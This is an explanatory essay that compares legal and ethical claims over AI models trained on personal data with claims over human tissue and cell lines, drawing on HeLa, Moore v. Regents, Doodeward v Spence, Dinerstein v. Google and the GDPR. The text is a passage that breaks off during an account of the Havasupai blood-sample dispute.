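# Rights over AI models trained on personal data, compared with rights over human tissue and cell lines

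## How a cell line is made from tissue and a model from data

AI models learn from examples, many of which concern people, such as hospital records, photographs, messages and posts on public websites. Courts and legislators have only partly settled whether those people have rights over the finished model. They may want to control how their data is used, withdraw later, or receive a share of the model's earnings. Doctors, patients and judges faced much the same claims decades earlier, when laboratories began turning patients' tissue into cell lines, which are populations of cells that grow from one sample and can keep dividing in the laboratory. Several writers now look to the tissue disputes for guidance on AI, but how much those disputes can help depends partly on how similar cell lines and models are, and so on how each is made.

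### From a biopsy to a cell line

A surgeon removes a tumour, or a small piece of one for diagnosis. The pathologist who examines it rarely needs all of it, and the hospital stores or incinerates the rest unless a researcher asks for some. If a researcher does, a technician cuts the tissue into fragments, often adds enzymes to separate the cells, and places the fragments or cells in a dish of culture medium, a warm liquid containing sugars, salts, amino acids and growth factors. Some cells settle and divide. When they crowd the dish, the technician moves a fraction of them into fresh dishes, and repeats this every few days.

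Normal human cells stop dividing after roughly fifty rounds, so the culture usually dies out. Some cancer cells have lost that limit, and researchers can also remove it by inserting certain genes. A population that keeps dividing is an immortal cell line. George Gey's laboratory at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore grew the first human immortal cell line, HeLa, in 1951 from a biopsy of Henrietta Lacks, a cancer patient whose permission nobody had asked. Beskow notes in *Lessons from HeLa Cells* (2016) that passing on tissue without permission was common practice at the time.

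A cell line is easy to distribute once it exists. A laboratory freezes a vial of cells and posts it, and the recipient thaws the cells and grows as many as it wants. Gey gave HeLa away, but others later charged for it. In 2024 the American Type Culture Collection, a repository that supplies laboratories, listed one order at $931.

Patents come at the end of this process. A patent lets its holder stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for twenty years, and in the United States it cannot cover something that merely occurs in nature. Col (2025), in *Sharing the Gold with the Mountain*, a student article on payment for health data, illustrates this limit with the Supreme Court's 2013 *Myriad* ruling, which refused patents on naturally occurring human genes but accepted that a company could patent DNA it had synthesised. So a patent on a cell line must be based on what the laboratory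 did to the cells, and the patient is not an inventor. Inventors can also patent things they make or discover with a cell line. *Who would own the HeLa cell line*, a study of how South African law would treat the case, puts the number of patents involving HeLa at almost 11,000.

### From a record to a model

*Responsible research in artificial intelligence* (Sharma, 2024), a short opinion column in the journal *AI & Society*, describes models that learn from electronic medical records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in newborn babies. Sharma is a neonatologist at Boston Children's Hospital.

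A hospital might hold a record of a baby's heart rate, temperature and blood results, and of whether the baby went on to develop sepsis. To build a training set, a research team copies the record, removes the name and other identifying details, and combines it with thousands of others. The original record stays at the hospital. The team often does not ask the parents, because in the United States an institutional review board (the committee that vets research on people) can exempt a study from consent where asking everyone is impractical.

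Training then repeats one small step a great many times. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start they are close to arbitrary. Suppose that the model, given this baby's readings, puts the probability of sepsis at 0.2, and the baby did develop it. The team's software scores the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened:

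L = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.61

A perfect prediction would score zero. The software next works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that limits the size of each shift. In the simplest kind of model (logistic regression), that rate is the predicted probability minus the true outcome, multiplied by the reading that the weight applies to. If the baby's heart rate, on a standardised scale, is 1, the rate is (0.2 − 1) × 1 = −0.8. With η at 0.01, a weight of 0.500 becomes 0.508. If nothing else changed, the model would now give this baby a probability of about 0.2013. In practice the software averages the shifts from a batch of records before it applies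 them, so no weight in the finished model comes from this baby's record alone. If the team deleted its copy of the record, the model would work exactly as before.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn by the same step, but their target is the next word, or fragment of a word, in a passage of text. Duffourc, Gerke and Kollnig (2024), in a law review article on personal data in generative AI, describe models with hundreds of billions of weights and note that Google trained one early system on 1.56 trillion words of public text and dialogue. Automated programs copy web pages in bulk, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a study of what the public and AI practitioners think of these practices, finds that the popular training collections consist largely of publicly available data. Image models are trained on a similar scale. One widely used dataset, DataComp, holds 12.8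 billion pairs of pictures and text. Some companies also use data from their own users. Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026), in *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, cite reporting that suggested Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, had used transcripts of therapy sessions, with identifying details removed, to develop a chatbot.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI did in 2022 when it charged $15 for 115 uses of its image generator DALL·E 2. Or it can publish the weights and let anyone copy them, run them and train them further. A developer that sells access can still replace the model, but one that has published the weights cannot recall the copies, just as Gey could not have recalled HeLa.

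### What a source may claim

The person a sample or record comes from, here called the source, can make three claims and may hold one without the others.

A claim to control use concerns the period before the cells go into culture or the record goes into training. People already try to exercise this claim over web data. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, examined DataComp and found that owners signal refusal through various channels, and that the collectors' software does not fully follow these signals.

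A claim to withdraw arises after the cell line or model exists. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, uses the term "reluctant data contributor" for people who would take their data out of training sets if someone informed them and gave them the choice.

A person can seek a share of the proceeds without trying to stop the use of their tissue or data. In *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence* (2019), the European Society of Radiology asked whether patients and hospitals have a right to some of the profit when a company builds a profitable product from patients' scans.

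### The legal terms

Conversion is the civil wrong of using another person's property as if it were one's own. It fits a source's claim that "those were my cells", but it fails if the source did not own the cells or data when the use began. A defendant can argue that the source never owned them, as the University of California argued successfully against a patient named John Moore, or that the source abandoned them, as people abandon rubbish.

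A claim of unjust enrichment does not require ownership in that sense. The claimant argues that someone has benefited at the claimant's expense and that it would be unfair to keep the benefit without paying for it. Bioethics Today's *Updating the Canon* gives the example of a neighbour who builds a fence out of your lumber without asking, and whom the law can require to pay for the benefit. Lacks's estate has relied on this theory against companies that sell or use HeLa.

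Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement, given with enough information to understand the choice. In medicine, doctors and researchers have a duty to obtain it, so a patient can sue over its absence without owning anything. Larrauri and colleagues distinguish it from two weaker arrangements that are often treated as consent. One is authorisation for secondary use, where the law lets an organisation reuse data without asking each person, for instance once it has removed the identifying details. The other is contractual assent, given by clicking "I agree" under terms of service, which most digital therapy platforms rely on.

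The remaining terms come from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. It also binds organisations outside the EU when they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the data subject. Data with names replaced by codes are still personal if someone can reasonably link them to the person, but truly anonymous data are not. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and it must answer the data subject's requests.

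A controller needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. One ground is consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that training makes these conditions hard to meet, because a writer cannot agree to specific uses of a text when the model's designers cannot predict what it will produce. Another ground is legitimate interest, which does not require consent. The controller must have a lawful interest, the use must be necessary for it, and the data subject's interests must not outweigh it. Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent.

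AI developers already rely on legitimate interest to process personal data, and lawyers dispute whether they may. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states' governments announced a common position on amending the GDPR on 21 October. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, says a new article in their text would allow developers to process personal data on this ground when they build and run AI systems. The text is only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments would leave the definition of personal data unchanged. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the Vienna privacy campaigners call the change "digital expropriation", using the language of property, which the GDPR mostly avoids.

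The rights to object and to erasure matter most after collection. Under the right to object, a person can oppose a use that rests on legitimate interest, for reasons arising from their own situation, and the controller must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override those reasons. The right to erasure, in Article 17, obliges the controller to delete personal data when the data are no longer needed, the person has withdrawn consent and no other ground remains, an objection has succeeded, or the use was unlawful. Exceptions include scientific research that deletion would seriously impair. The GDPR does not give the data subject a share of the controller's revenue.

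### Likenesses and differences

The first three rows below are likenesses and the last four are differences.

| | Cell line | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Source's knowledge | Often none, historically | Often none |
| Lifespan | Can outlive the source | Can outlive the source |
| Skilled work | The laboratory's | The developer's |
| Raw material | Culture uses up the sample | Copying leaves the record intact |
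| Number of sources | One | Usually thousands to millions |
| What the product carries | The source's genome, in the cells | Disputed |
| Later combination | Limited by what the cells contain | Developers can merge data sets and draw new inferences |

When one laboratory uses up the tissue from a biopsy, none is left for others. Once a cell line has been grown from the biopsy, however, its cells are almost as easy to multiply as a file is to copy, so tissue and data differ less as raw materials than they seem to.

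The number of contributors matters most for money. One person's health data have little value alone, as Col points out, while one person's unusual cells can start a whole cell line. Some people whose data train a model are exceptions. *Can There be Art Without an Artist?* (Ghosh and Fossas, 2022) shows users of the image generator Stable Diffusion imitating particular living artists by name, and such an artist looks much more like the source of a cell line than like one contributor among thousands.

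The cells in a cell line hold identifiable genetic information for as long as they are kept alive, and *Who Can Use Your Cells or Tissues for Scientific Research?* adds that some of it also describes relatives of the person the tissue came from. Experts disagree about what a model retains from its training data. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, argued in a February 2026 brief that a language model's weights encode probabilities across language and store no retrievable records. The counterargument is that models can memorise particular training examples, retaining them closely enough that someone can reproduce or detect them. ICLE accepts that this happens but considers it rare.

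### Who has drawn the comparison

Nearly everyone who compares cell lines with AI models wants the people whose tissue or data is used to get more than they do now. In an appendix to their paper on art, Ghosh and Fossas use HeLa as a warning about excluding the people behind a technology. They ask dataset makers to get artists' consent, and model makers to provide tools for unlearning a work if its owner later withdraws consent.

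Sharma asks for less. He accepts that hospitals cannot get consent from every patient whose old records go into a model, or pay each of them. He wants hospitals to tell patients that their records may train AI, researchers to thank them in publications, and developers to make the product available to the community it came from. He also concedes that nobody takes a physical sample and that the records are pooled and de-identified. Larrauri and colleagues, writing about therapy transcripts two years later, draw a stricter conclusion from the same history. They want separate opt-in consent for training and patients on the boards that govern it. The proposals probably differ more because of the data than because of Lacks, since a therapy session reveals far more about a patient than a temperature chart does.

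In *Disrupting the biospecimen "treasure trove"*, published in *Science* in August 2025, Wolf, Kench and Gross write mainly about tissue. They see growing discontent, from Lacks to the genetic testing company 23andMe, with a system in which third parties own human specimens and keep all the profit, and they say that AI's demand for data amplifies it. Their remedy is decentralised biobanking, which reconnects donors with their stored specimens. Gross has a stake in this remedy, though that does not make the complaint wrong. *Decentralized Biobanking Pathway to Precision Medicine* (Gross, Dewan and colleagues, 2025) lists her affiliation with a company called de-bi, co.

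All of these writers start with Lacks, whose doctors told her nothing, and that choice favours the source. Wong, in *Who owns data about you?*, also discusses cases that sources lost. She calls HeLa a "co-creation" of patient and scientists, and asks whether companies should be free to treat the traces of daily life as waste, much as judges treated excised tissue. One of her cases is Moore's, which she attributes to the US Supreme Court, but the Supreme Court of California decided it in 1990. That court's reasons for refusing him ownership of his cells remain the main legal support for the view that the maker owes the source nothing.

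## The view that the maker owes the source nothing

On this view, people whose tissue or data go into a product have no claim on the product. They have lost nothing they meant to keep, since the hospital would otherwise have burned the tissue, and copying a record leaves the original where it was. Nearly all the value comes from work that others did and paid for. Later buyers and borrowers also need to know that no stranger will claim to own what they are using. John Moore's lawsuit put these arguments before a court, on facts very unfavorable to the maker.

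### Moore's spleen

Moore had hairy-cell leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells, and went to the medical centre of the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1976. The account below comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990). No trial had taken place. The defendants argued that Moore had no case even if everything in his complaint was true, so the judges assumed that it was.

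Moore's doctor, David Golde, told him that he had reason to fear for his life and should have his spleen removed. Moore signed a consent form. Before the operation, Golde and a university researcher, Shirley Quan, arranged to take parts of the spleen for research unrelated to Moore's care, without telling him. Surgeons removed the spleen on 20 October. For almost seven years afterwards, Golde had Moore travel from Seattle for visits, during which Golde took more blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. When Moore asked whether any of it had commercial value, the defendants told him that it had none.

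By August 1979 Golde had grown a cell line from Moore's T-lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The Regents, who govern the university, applied for a patent on the line in January 1981 and received it in March 1984, listing Golde and Quan as the inventors.

Accounts of the case often misstate the sums involved. Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, gave Golde the rights to 75,000 of its shares and agreed to pay him and the Regents at least $330,000 over three years for exclusive access to the research. The drug company Sandoz joined the agreement in June 1982 and added $110,000, bringing the cash to at least $440,000. The opinion also mentions $3.01 billion, which Moore's complaint took from trade publications. That figure is a forecast of the 1990 market for a range of lymphokines, the immune-system proteins that his cells made in unusual quantities, and not the value of his cells.

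### Why the court refused him ownership

Moore sued for conversion, and Justice Panelli, writing for the majority, first asked whether existing law covered the claim. Moore had never expected to get his cells back, so he could win only if he still owned them after the operation, and the majority doubted that he did.

One reason was that no court had ever imposed liability for conversion over the use of human cells in medical research. The majority also thought judges should look to the separate statutes on blood, organs, corneas and corpses before they turned to the general law of property. Moore relied on cases holding that people have a proprietary interest in their own likeness, which businesses may not use without permission, and argued that his genetic material was far more his own than his face. The majority replied that lymphokines and the genes for them have the same structure in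 every human being. A footnote attributes even the unusual output of Moore's cells to a virus that had infected them and had the same effect on normal cells in the laboratory.

California law also required the destruction of human tissue once scientific use of it had ended. The majority admitted that the legislature had passed this rule for safety, not to decide who owned the tissue. Still, the rule left patients with so little control over removed tissue that the majority would not assume they owned it.

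The majority's last reason was that the patented line was factually and legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body. Cells change as they adapt to growing in a dish. Established lines often have abnormal numbers of chromosomes, and Moore's had begun to produce defective forms of the virus and to grow in new media. Legally, the grant of the patent had already settled that the line was an invention.

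Even if Moore did not own the cell line, that last step does not show that he had stopped owning the spleen. Someone who makes wine from a neighbour's grapes has made something new and may own it, but has still used the neighbour's grapes.

The majority probably saw that these reasons would not settle the matter, because it went on to ask whether the law of conversion should expand to cover Moore. It worried mainly about people who had done nothing wrong. Conversion is a strict liability wrong, so a person who uses someone else's property is liable even without knowing whose it was. Tissue repositories were answering tens of thousands of requests a year, and in one survey 49 per cent of researchers at medical institutions used human tissue or cells. Any of them could face a suit over a consent form they had never seen. Panelli wrote that each sample would be a ticket in a "litigation lottery".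 He relied on the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, which had warned that companies were unlikely to invest heavily in a product without clear title to it. He thought careful paperwork would not remove the risk, because a patient can dispute a consent form years later and nobody could collect new waivers for the thousands of lines already in the repositories.

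The majority gave two more reasons for not extending the law of conversion. A legislature can hold hearings and gather evidence, which a court cannot easily do. And patients already had protection, because a doctor must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his judgment. The court let Moore continue his suit against Golde for breach of that duty. It did not hold that removed cells can never be property for any purpose.

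Justice Arabian joined the majority and added a moral objection. He wrote that Moore, in claiming a right to sell his own tissue, was asking the court to "commingle the sacred with the profane", and he feared what a market in body parts would do to human dignity. But a market already existed. Golde and the Regents had sold access to Moore's cells, and the ruling let them keep the proceeds. Arabian acknowledged the apparent injustice and mentioned a proposal for a licensing scheme with a fixed rate of profit sharing, which he thought would avoid the objections to a free market. He therefore objected less to paying patients than to private sale and to judges creating a right to it. His objection has less force for data, since few people think that selling their purchase history degrades the body.

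### Work and skill

Moore's case shows why a source might have no title to the product, and a much older Australian case supports giving title to the maker.

In 1868 a woman in New Zealand gave birth to a stillborn child with two heads. Her doctor took the body, preserved it in a bottle of spirits and kept it in his surgery as a curiosity. After he died in 1870, it was sold at auction with his other belongings for about £36. A man named Doodeward later acquired it and exhibited it for money until the police seized it. They returned the bottle and the spirits but kept the body, and he sued to get it back.

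Traditionally, English law held that nobody can own a corpse. In the High Court of Australia's *Doodeward v Spence* (1908), Chief Justice Griffith made an exception. He held that a person who lawfully possesses a body or body part gains a right to keep it if their lawful work or skill has given it attributes that distinguish it from a corpse awaiting burial. Griffith conceded that the doctor who preserved the body had done "perhaps not much" work, but thought it enough. Justice Higgins dissented. He said that nobody had exercised any skill on the body, and that the majority's rule would require courts to help a body snatcher recover a stolen corpse from another thief.

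On the wording of Griffith's test, training a model looks like an easier case of work and skill than preserving a specimen in a jar. A developer collects and cleans the records, chooses the model's design and pays for the computing. The resulting weights have abilities that no single record has.

The rest of the test is harder to meet. Griffith required lawful possession before the work began, so the work cannot make up for an unlawful taking, and most disputes over training data are about whether the taking was lawful. The right he recognised was also limited. Doodeward could assert it against a police officer with no better claim, but Griffith left open the position of anyone entitled to the body for burial, and the child's parents were not in court. His judgment therefore offers little guidance on a dispute between a maker and a source.

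The exception also solves a problem that AI developers do not have. Griffith needed it because a corpse belonged to nobody, whereas people whose data trained a model rarely claim to own its weights. They dispute whether the developer may use their data without restriction or payment, and the developer's ownership of the weights does not settle that.

Even for bodies, the person who did the work seldom ends up with the property. Falconer (2019), in *Dismantling Doodeward*, reviewed the cases where courts in Australia and elsewhere have applied the exception. In *Leeburn v Derndorfer* (2004), a dispute between a dead man's children over his ashes, the judge held that cremation was work or skill and had turned the body into property. On a strict reading, the crematorium should have owned the ashes, but the judge made the children trustees of them. Falconer found that courts almost always add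 some such step to give the property to whoever they think should have it.

She would drop the exception in favour of an approach that Australian courts have used since 2000 for tissue taken from living people. The judge asks whether the material is physically separate from the person and whether there are practical reasons to treat it as property, and considers the legal and factual setting of the dispute. New Zealand's High Court has rejected the work-or-skill exception outright. Falconer argues that it is probably no longer law in England either, because the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2010 in a case about sperm samples from living men.

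Simana (2023), in *Genetic Property Governance*, criticises American law for allowing only one owner of a person's genome, either the person or whoever extracted it. She thinks several people can have legitimate interests in it at once, based on labour, possession or the genome's tie to the person. If she is right, a laboratory's work earns it a share in the genome, but the source keeps some claim too.

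### Hospital records and Google

The closest American court case on AI began at the University of Chicago's hospital. In 2016 the university agreed to give Google the records of every adult patient it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google wanted to use them to train software that would predict patients' medical needs. The university was to remove direct identifiers but leave the dates of treatment. Google promised not to identify anyone, and the university would receive a perpetual licence to use the resulting models in its non-commercial research.

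Matt Dinerstein had stayed at the hospital twice in June 2015. He sued for himself and the other patients, arguing that the university had broken its promise of confidentiality. He had used a smartphone with Google apps in the hospital, and said Google could identify him by matching his phone's location history with the dates in the records. A federal trial judge dismissed the case in 2020, mostly because he had not stated a valid claim under Illinois law.

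The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, upheld the dismissal on a different ground in *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023). A plaintiff in an American federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury that has happened or, for a court order against future conduct, is about to happen. The judges found no such injury because Dinerstein did not allege that Google had identified him, and they considered the risk that it might do so too speculative, especially as Google had promised not to. They also held that a breach of contract is not itself an injury if it causes no harm.

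Dinerstein also argued that the university had gained a valuable licence from his records and owed him a share or at least a reasonable royalty. The court rejected this for several reasons. He had signed a form agreeing that he would receive no compensation for research. Under Illinois law, medical records belong to the provider, and a patient may inspect and copy them but has no property in them. Most importantly, a plaintiff must show a loss of his own, not merely the defendant's gain, and Dinerstein had not alleged that Google's use made his information worth any less to him.

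This helps developers, but the court decided only that a federal court could not hear the case, not that developers owe nothing. It left open whether a hospital may promise confidentiality and then share records for training, and it remarked that people with novel claims under state law should take them to state courts. The outcome also depended heavily on the removal of names and on Google's promise. A company that trains on named profiles, or on transcripts that its own staff can trace to a customer, could not make the same privacy argument.

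The rule about loss and gain applies more widely than the others, because copying data almost never takes it away from anyone. A person who must show a loss can rarely complain about training itself. Moore had the same difficulty, since he had no use for his spleen. The majority in his case called the money he wanted a "highly theoretical windfall".

### Why not let people own their data?

A legislature could change these results by making data the property of the people it describes, as some writers want. *The Path to Better Health*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI will not fulfil its promise in health care until patients own their records, because patients who do not trust the system will not share enough data.

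Jorge Contreras, a law professor at the University of Utah, is the most persistent opponent of health data ownership. In *The False Promise of Health Data Ownership* (2019), he first asks whether health information can be property at all. Judges look for something with clear boundaries that one person can possess exclusively and has a good reason to keep from others. A diagnosis fits this description badly because its boundaries are hard to define, and the doctor, the laboratory and the insurer all know it.

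Contreras then considers what would happen if a legislature created the right anyway. Researchers and public health agencies would face heavy costs in finding and dealing with owners. Lawmakers could add exceptions for epidemics or for data whose owners nobody can trace, but he thinks a right needing so many exceptions may not be worth creating. A legislature that had given every citizen ownership of health data also could not easily cut the right back, because the US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property. He suspects the main winners would be start-ups that offer to sell people's data for them and keep part of the price.

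In *Property rules and liability rules for genetic data*, Contreras argues that research on genetic data should be presumed permitted, but that researchers should be liable when they overstep, for example by disclosing private information or recruiting people by deception. He relies on a standard distinction in legal theory. Under a property rule, a user must get the owner's permission first. Under a liability rule, a user may go ahead but must pay for the harm done.

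Barbara Evans, then a law professor at the University of Houston, thought the argument over data ownership was a distraction. In *Much Ado About Data Ownership* (2011), she compared the rights patients would have if they owned their data with those they already had under US privacy and research rules, and found the two very similar. Ownership would still allow some uses without consent, on much the same grounds as the existing rules, because American owners have never had absolute control of their property. Liddell, Simon and Lucassen (2021), in *Patient data ownership*, likewise concluded that making health information property under British law would bring only slight advantages.

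Evans also argued that raw patient records become valuable only once someone has converted them to a common format, linked them and made them searchable, and that this work costs money. This is the maker's argument from labour, applied to the work of database staff instead of cell biologists.

Her argument about refusals is more original. A typical drug trial needs between 600 and 3,000 people, and if one person declines, the organisers can recruit another. Research on existing records, however, gives reliable results only if the records represent everyone. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, perhaps by being sicker or less trusting, and their absence then distorts the findings for all the other patients. A refusal can therefore make a records study, or a model trained on the same records, worse for people who had no say in the refusal.

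Ownership could also fail because too many people hold rights. The law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg made that argument about biomedical research in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?*, a 1998 article in *Science*. When nobody can exclude anyone from a pasture, farmers overgraze it. Heller and Eisenberg described the reverse, an "anticommons", in which many people can each exclude the others and the resource goes to waste. In their example, a drug developer needs licences for many separately patented gene fragments, and any one patent holder can stop the project.

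Some arithmetic shows how badly this could go for AI. Suppose that each of n people can block a product and that each does so, independently, with probability q. The chance that nobody blocks it is

P = (1 − q)ⁿ

A laboratory making a cell line has one person to ask. If a developer trains a model on the data of a million people, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000. If one objection were enough to block the model, the developer would almost certainly lose it.

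But the anticommons argument assumes that each contributor has a veto over the finished model. If people can only refuse before training, the developer leaves out about ten records in a million and trains on the rest. The argument is therefore strong against shared ownership of the model but weak against a right to opt out beforehand. Evans's worry about distorted data is a better objection to that right, but only if many people refuse. Heller and Eisenberg were also writing about patents, which universities and companies hold, so the owners who blocked research in their account were makers, not patients.

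### Does the burden fall on the innocent?

The majority in Moore's case wanted to protect a scientist who orders a vial from a repository and has no idea that the patient objected. The AI equivalent would be a hospital that buys a sepsis predictor, or a programmer who downloads a published model and adapts it. A firm that collected the training data itself is in a different position, because it chose the sources and knows, or can find out, whether it asked anyone. Google in Dinerstein's case is somewhere in between, since it received the records from the university but knew where they came from and on what terms.

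Justice Broussard, who dissented in part, pointed out that Moore was not suing innocent users of repositories, only people who allegedly knew what had happened or had profited from it. The majority answered that if Moore still owned his cells because Golde had deceived him, he owned them even in the laboratories of innocent researchers, and nobody could be sure that a consent was valid until a court had ruled on it.

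The majority's strongest point, its concern for innocent researchers, justifies denying the source property in the product, but it does not show that the original collector owes the source nothing. Contreras's liability rules would allow the source to claim money from the firm that did the collecting, without affecting any later user's title.

The majority's confidence that patients had other protection does not carry over well to AI models either. It rested on a doctor's duties, and the court noted that the Regents, Quan and the two companies had no such duties to Moore. A firm that copies photographs from the web has no such duties to the people in them. The GDPR fills some of this gap in the European Union. It gives people rights to object and to erasure that continue after collection, whereas California's tissue statute left patients with almost no control. Americans have less protection,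 so this part of the court's reasoning is weakest for them.

Other parts of the majority's reasoning carry over better. A model that learns that a raised heart rate can be a sign of sepsis has learned something about babies in general, much as lymphokines are the same in everyone. But the majority contrasted lymphokines with a name or a face. Some generators can imitate a particular artist on request, and in that case the court's distinction favours the artist.

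The majority had little evidence beyond a forecast that sources' claims would slow research. The Office of Technology Assessment had written that uncertainty over title "could be detrimental". Yet when a dissenting judge said that laboratories were already restricting the exchange of cells, the majority answered that exchange was still essentially unrestricted in the most important areas of research. Nobody knew at the time who had title to the cells, so if exchange was flourishing anyway, the uncertainty cannot have been doing much damage. Evans's account of data supports the same conclusion, since she blames poor infrastructure, not unsettled ownership, for the difficulty of getting health records to researchers.

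Studies of the anticommons have mostly looked at patents. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biomedical scientists for *View from the Bench* (2005) and found that very few had delayed a project because of somebody else's patent, though many had trouble getting materials from other laboratories. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of patients' rights. Samples have clearly been lost in at least one case. In 2009 parents in Texas sued over the state's storage of newborn babies' blood samples for research without consent, and the state agreed to destroy more than five million of them. The parents objected to the lack of consent, however, so the state could have avoided the complaint by asking.

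Oregon was the first American state to make genetic information the property of the person it came from. Contreras records that the state repealed that provision in 2001 after an advisory committee recommended doing so. Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana also passed laws of this kind. Comparing genetic research in those states with research elsewhere would test the majority's fear far better than the forecast the majority relied on.

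## The view that people must agree before their data are used

People who think consent must come first focus on the moment when a colleague of the surgeon carries the tissue to a laboratory or a program copies a record into a training set, whereas the case for the maker is mostly about who made the finished product, who paid for it and who might buy it later. They say that a person who never agreed to that use has already been wronged, even if the person lost no money and no stranger ever learned their name. They also want consent sought early for a practical reason, since a refusal may achieve very little once a cell line or a model exists and others have copies.

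Even the court that refused John Moore ownership of his cells accepted part of this.

### What Moore won

The Supreme Court of California held in 1990 that Moore's doctor, David Golde, had to tell him about any research or financial interest unrelated to Moore's health that might affect Golde's medical judgment. The judges thought a reasonable patient would want to know this before agreeing to an operation. A doctor with a research project might order a test that is useful to science but does little or nothing for the patient, who would have no way of telling. A patient could sue for breach of the doctor's duty to put the patient first or for lack of informed consent. The duty to disclose also covered the years after the operation, when Golde kept calling Moore back to Los Angeles for more samples.

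Lori Andrews, a professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, had argued for this result in a brief she wrote to the court with Marjorie Shultz. In *Skin in the Game*, Andrews (2025) traces a change in medical ethics to the ruling. Under the American Medical Association's code, doctors should now disclose possible commercial uses of a patient's tissue, and share profits with the patient if a lawful contract provides for it.

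The holding protects people from an adviser with a hidden interest. It suits the case of a therapist whose employer trains a chatbot on her sessions, because she could be tempted to prolong a treatment or steer a conversation to get a more useful transcript. It applies poorly to most other training data, since most people whose data end up in a model had no adviser involved.

### Why two judges wanted more

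Justice Stanley Mosk, dissenting, thought the majority had given Moore a right that would seldom help anyone. To win damages for lack of consent, a patient must show that a reasonable person in his position would have refused the procedure if told the truth. Moore had leukaemia and reason to fear for his life, and hardly anyone in that position would refuse to have a diseased spleen removed in order to prevent a patent. (Mosk's point is weaker for the later visits, since a reasonable person might well decline to fly from Seattle to give bone marrow for somebody else's research.) The right also allowed Moore only to refuse, not to consent on condition that he shared in the proceeds. The researcher and the companies, who stood to profit along with Golde, had no duty to tell Moore anything.

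Mosk would have recognised a property right. The majority had inferred that patients probably do not own their removed tissue, because the law limits what they may do with it. Mosk answered that property is a bundle of separate rights, and that the law often takes some away and leaves the rest. An angler, for example, may eat a fish or give it away but not sell it, yet still owns it. Mosk thought Moore had at least the right to do with his own tissue what the defendants did with it, including making a deal with a drug company.

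Justice Allen Broussard agreed with the majority about disclosure but dissented on conversion. He argued that a patient has a right, before an operation, to decide what will happen to the removed tissue, and this argument did not require that patients always go on owning their tissue afterwards. People already have a similar right under the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets them donate organs at death and choose the recipient and the purpose. Golde interfered with Moore's right by hiding his plans. Broussard added that if a rival company had stolen the cells from the university's laboratory, the university could surely have sued for conversion. The ruling therefore kept only Moore out of the market for his cells. Broussard accepted that Moore's damages might not include the value of the patent.

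Broussard's argument applies to data more easily than Mosk's because it depends on what the collector concealed and does not settle who owns the material. But Mosk's complaint about having only a right to refuse applies almost word for word to European data protection law, which lets a person object to training but not set terms for it.

### Andrews's case for tissue as property

Andrews has worked without payment for several people who sued over their tissue, so she writes as an advocate as well as a scholar. She mainly argues that the law already treats tissue as property when anyone other than the person it came from wants it. The American Type Culture Collection, the repository that sells HeLa cells, also sells Moore's cells for $708 an order.

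Her best precedent is a case she helped to bring in Virginia in the 1980s. Risa and Steven York had left a frozen embryo at a fertility clinic. When they moved to Los Angeles and wanted to take it with them, the clinic refused, saying their consent form allowed them only to have it destroyed, donate it to another couple or give it to research. The judge held that the clinic was a bailee, someone who looks after another person's goods and must return them, like a garage with a parked car. The Yorks took the embryo home. In a later case, an assistant at a Michigan hospital had removed dead patients' eyes after autopsies and sold them. A federal appeals court ruled that the relatives had a constitutionally protected property interest in the bodies.

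Andrews thinks the duty to disclose has not changed hospital practice enough. At a Northwestern University clinic, a receptionist asked her to sign a small electronic pad, saying it was only for the insurance bill. Andrews asked to see the document, which was four single-spaced pages long and included a provision in which she agreed to research on her tissue. When she asked to delete the provision, the staff told her she could not see her doctor unless she accepted it. A national commission estimated in 1999 that American repositories held more than 282 million identifiable specimens from over 176 million people.

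The Yorks' case supports Andrews less than it first appears to, because they had stored the embryo for their own use and expected it back, whereas patients don't expect a removed spleen back. When patients gave tissue to a university for prostate cancer research, a federal appeals court treated it as a gift and refused to let them move it elsewhere. American courts seem to give people much stronger rights over tissue they deposit than over tissue they hand over. If judges drew the same line for data, they would protect an email account, since the provider holds the messages for the user, but not a public restaurant review.

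### When the group should decide

Property and consent both give the decision to one person. In some disputes over tissue, a family or a tribe objected, partly because nobody had asked them as a group.

The Havasupai, who live in and around the Grand Canyon, have one of the highest rates of type 2 diabetes in the world. It affects more than half of the women and over a third of the men. Researchers from Arizona State University collected about 400 blood samples to study the disease. Members of the tribe later sued, saying that the university had also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. They considered the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding stigmatising, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its own origins. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members and returned the samples.

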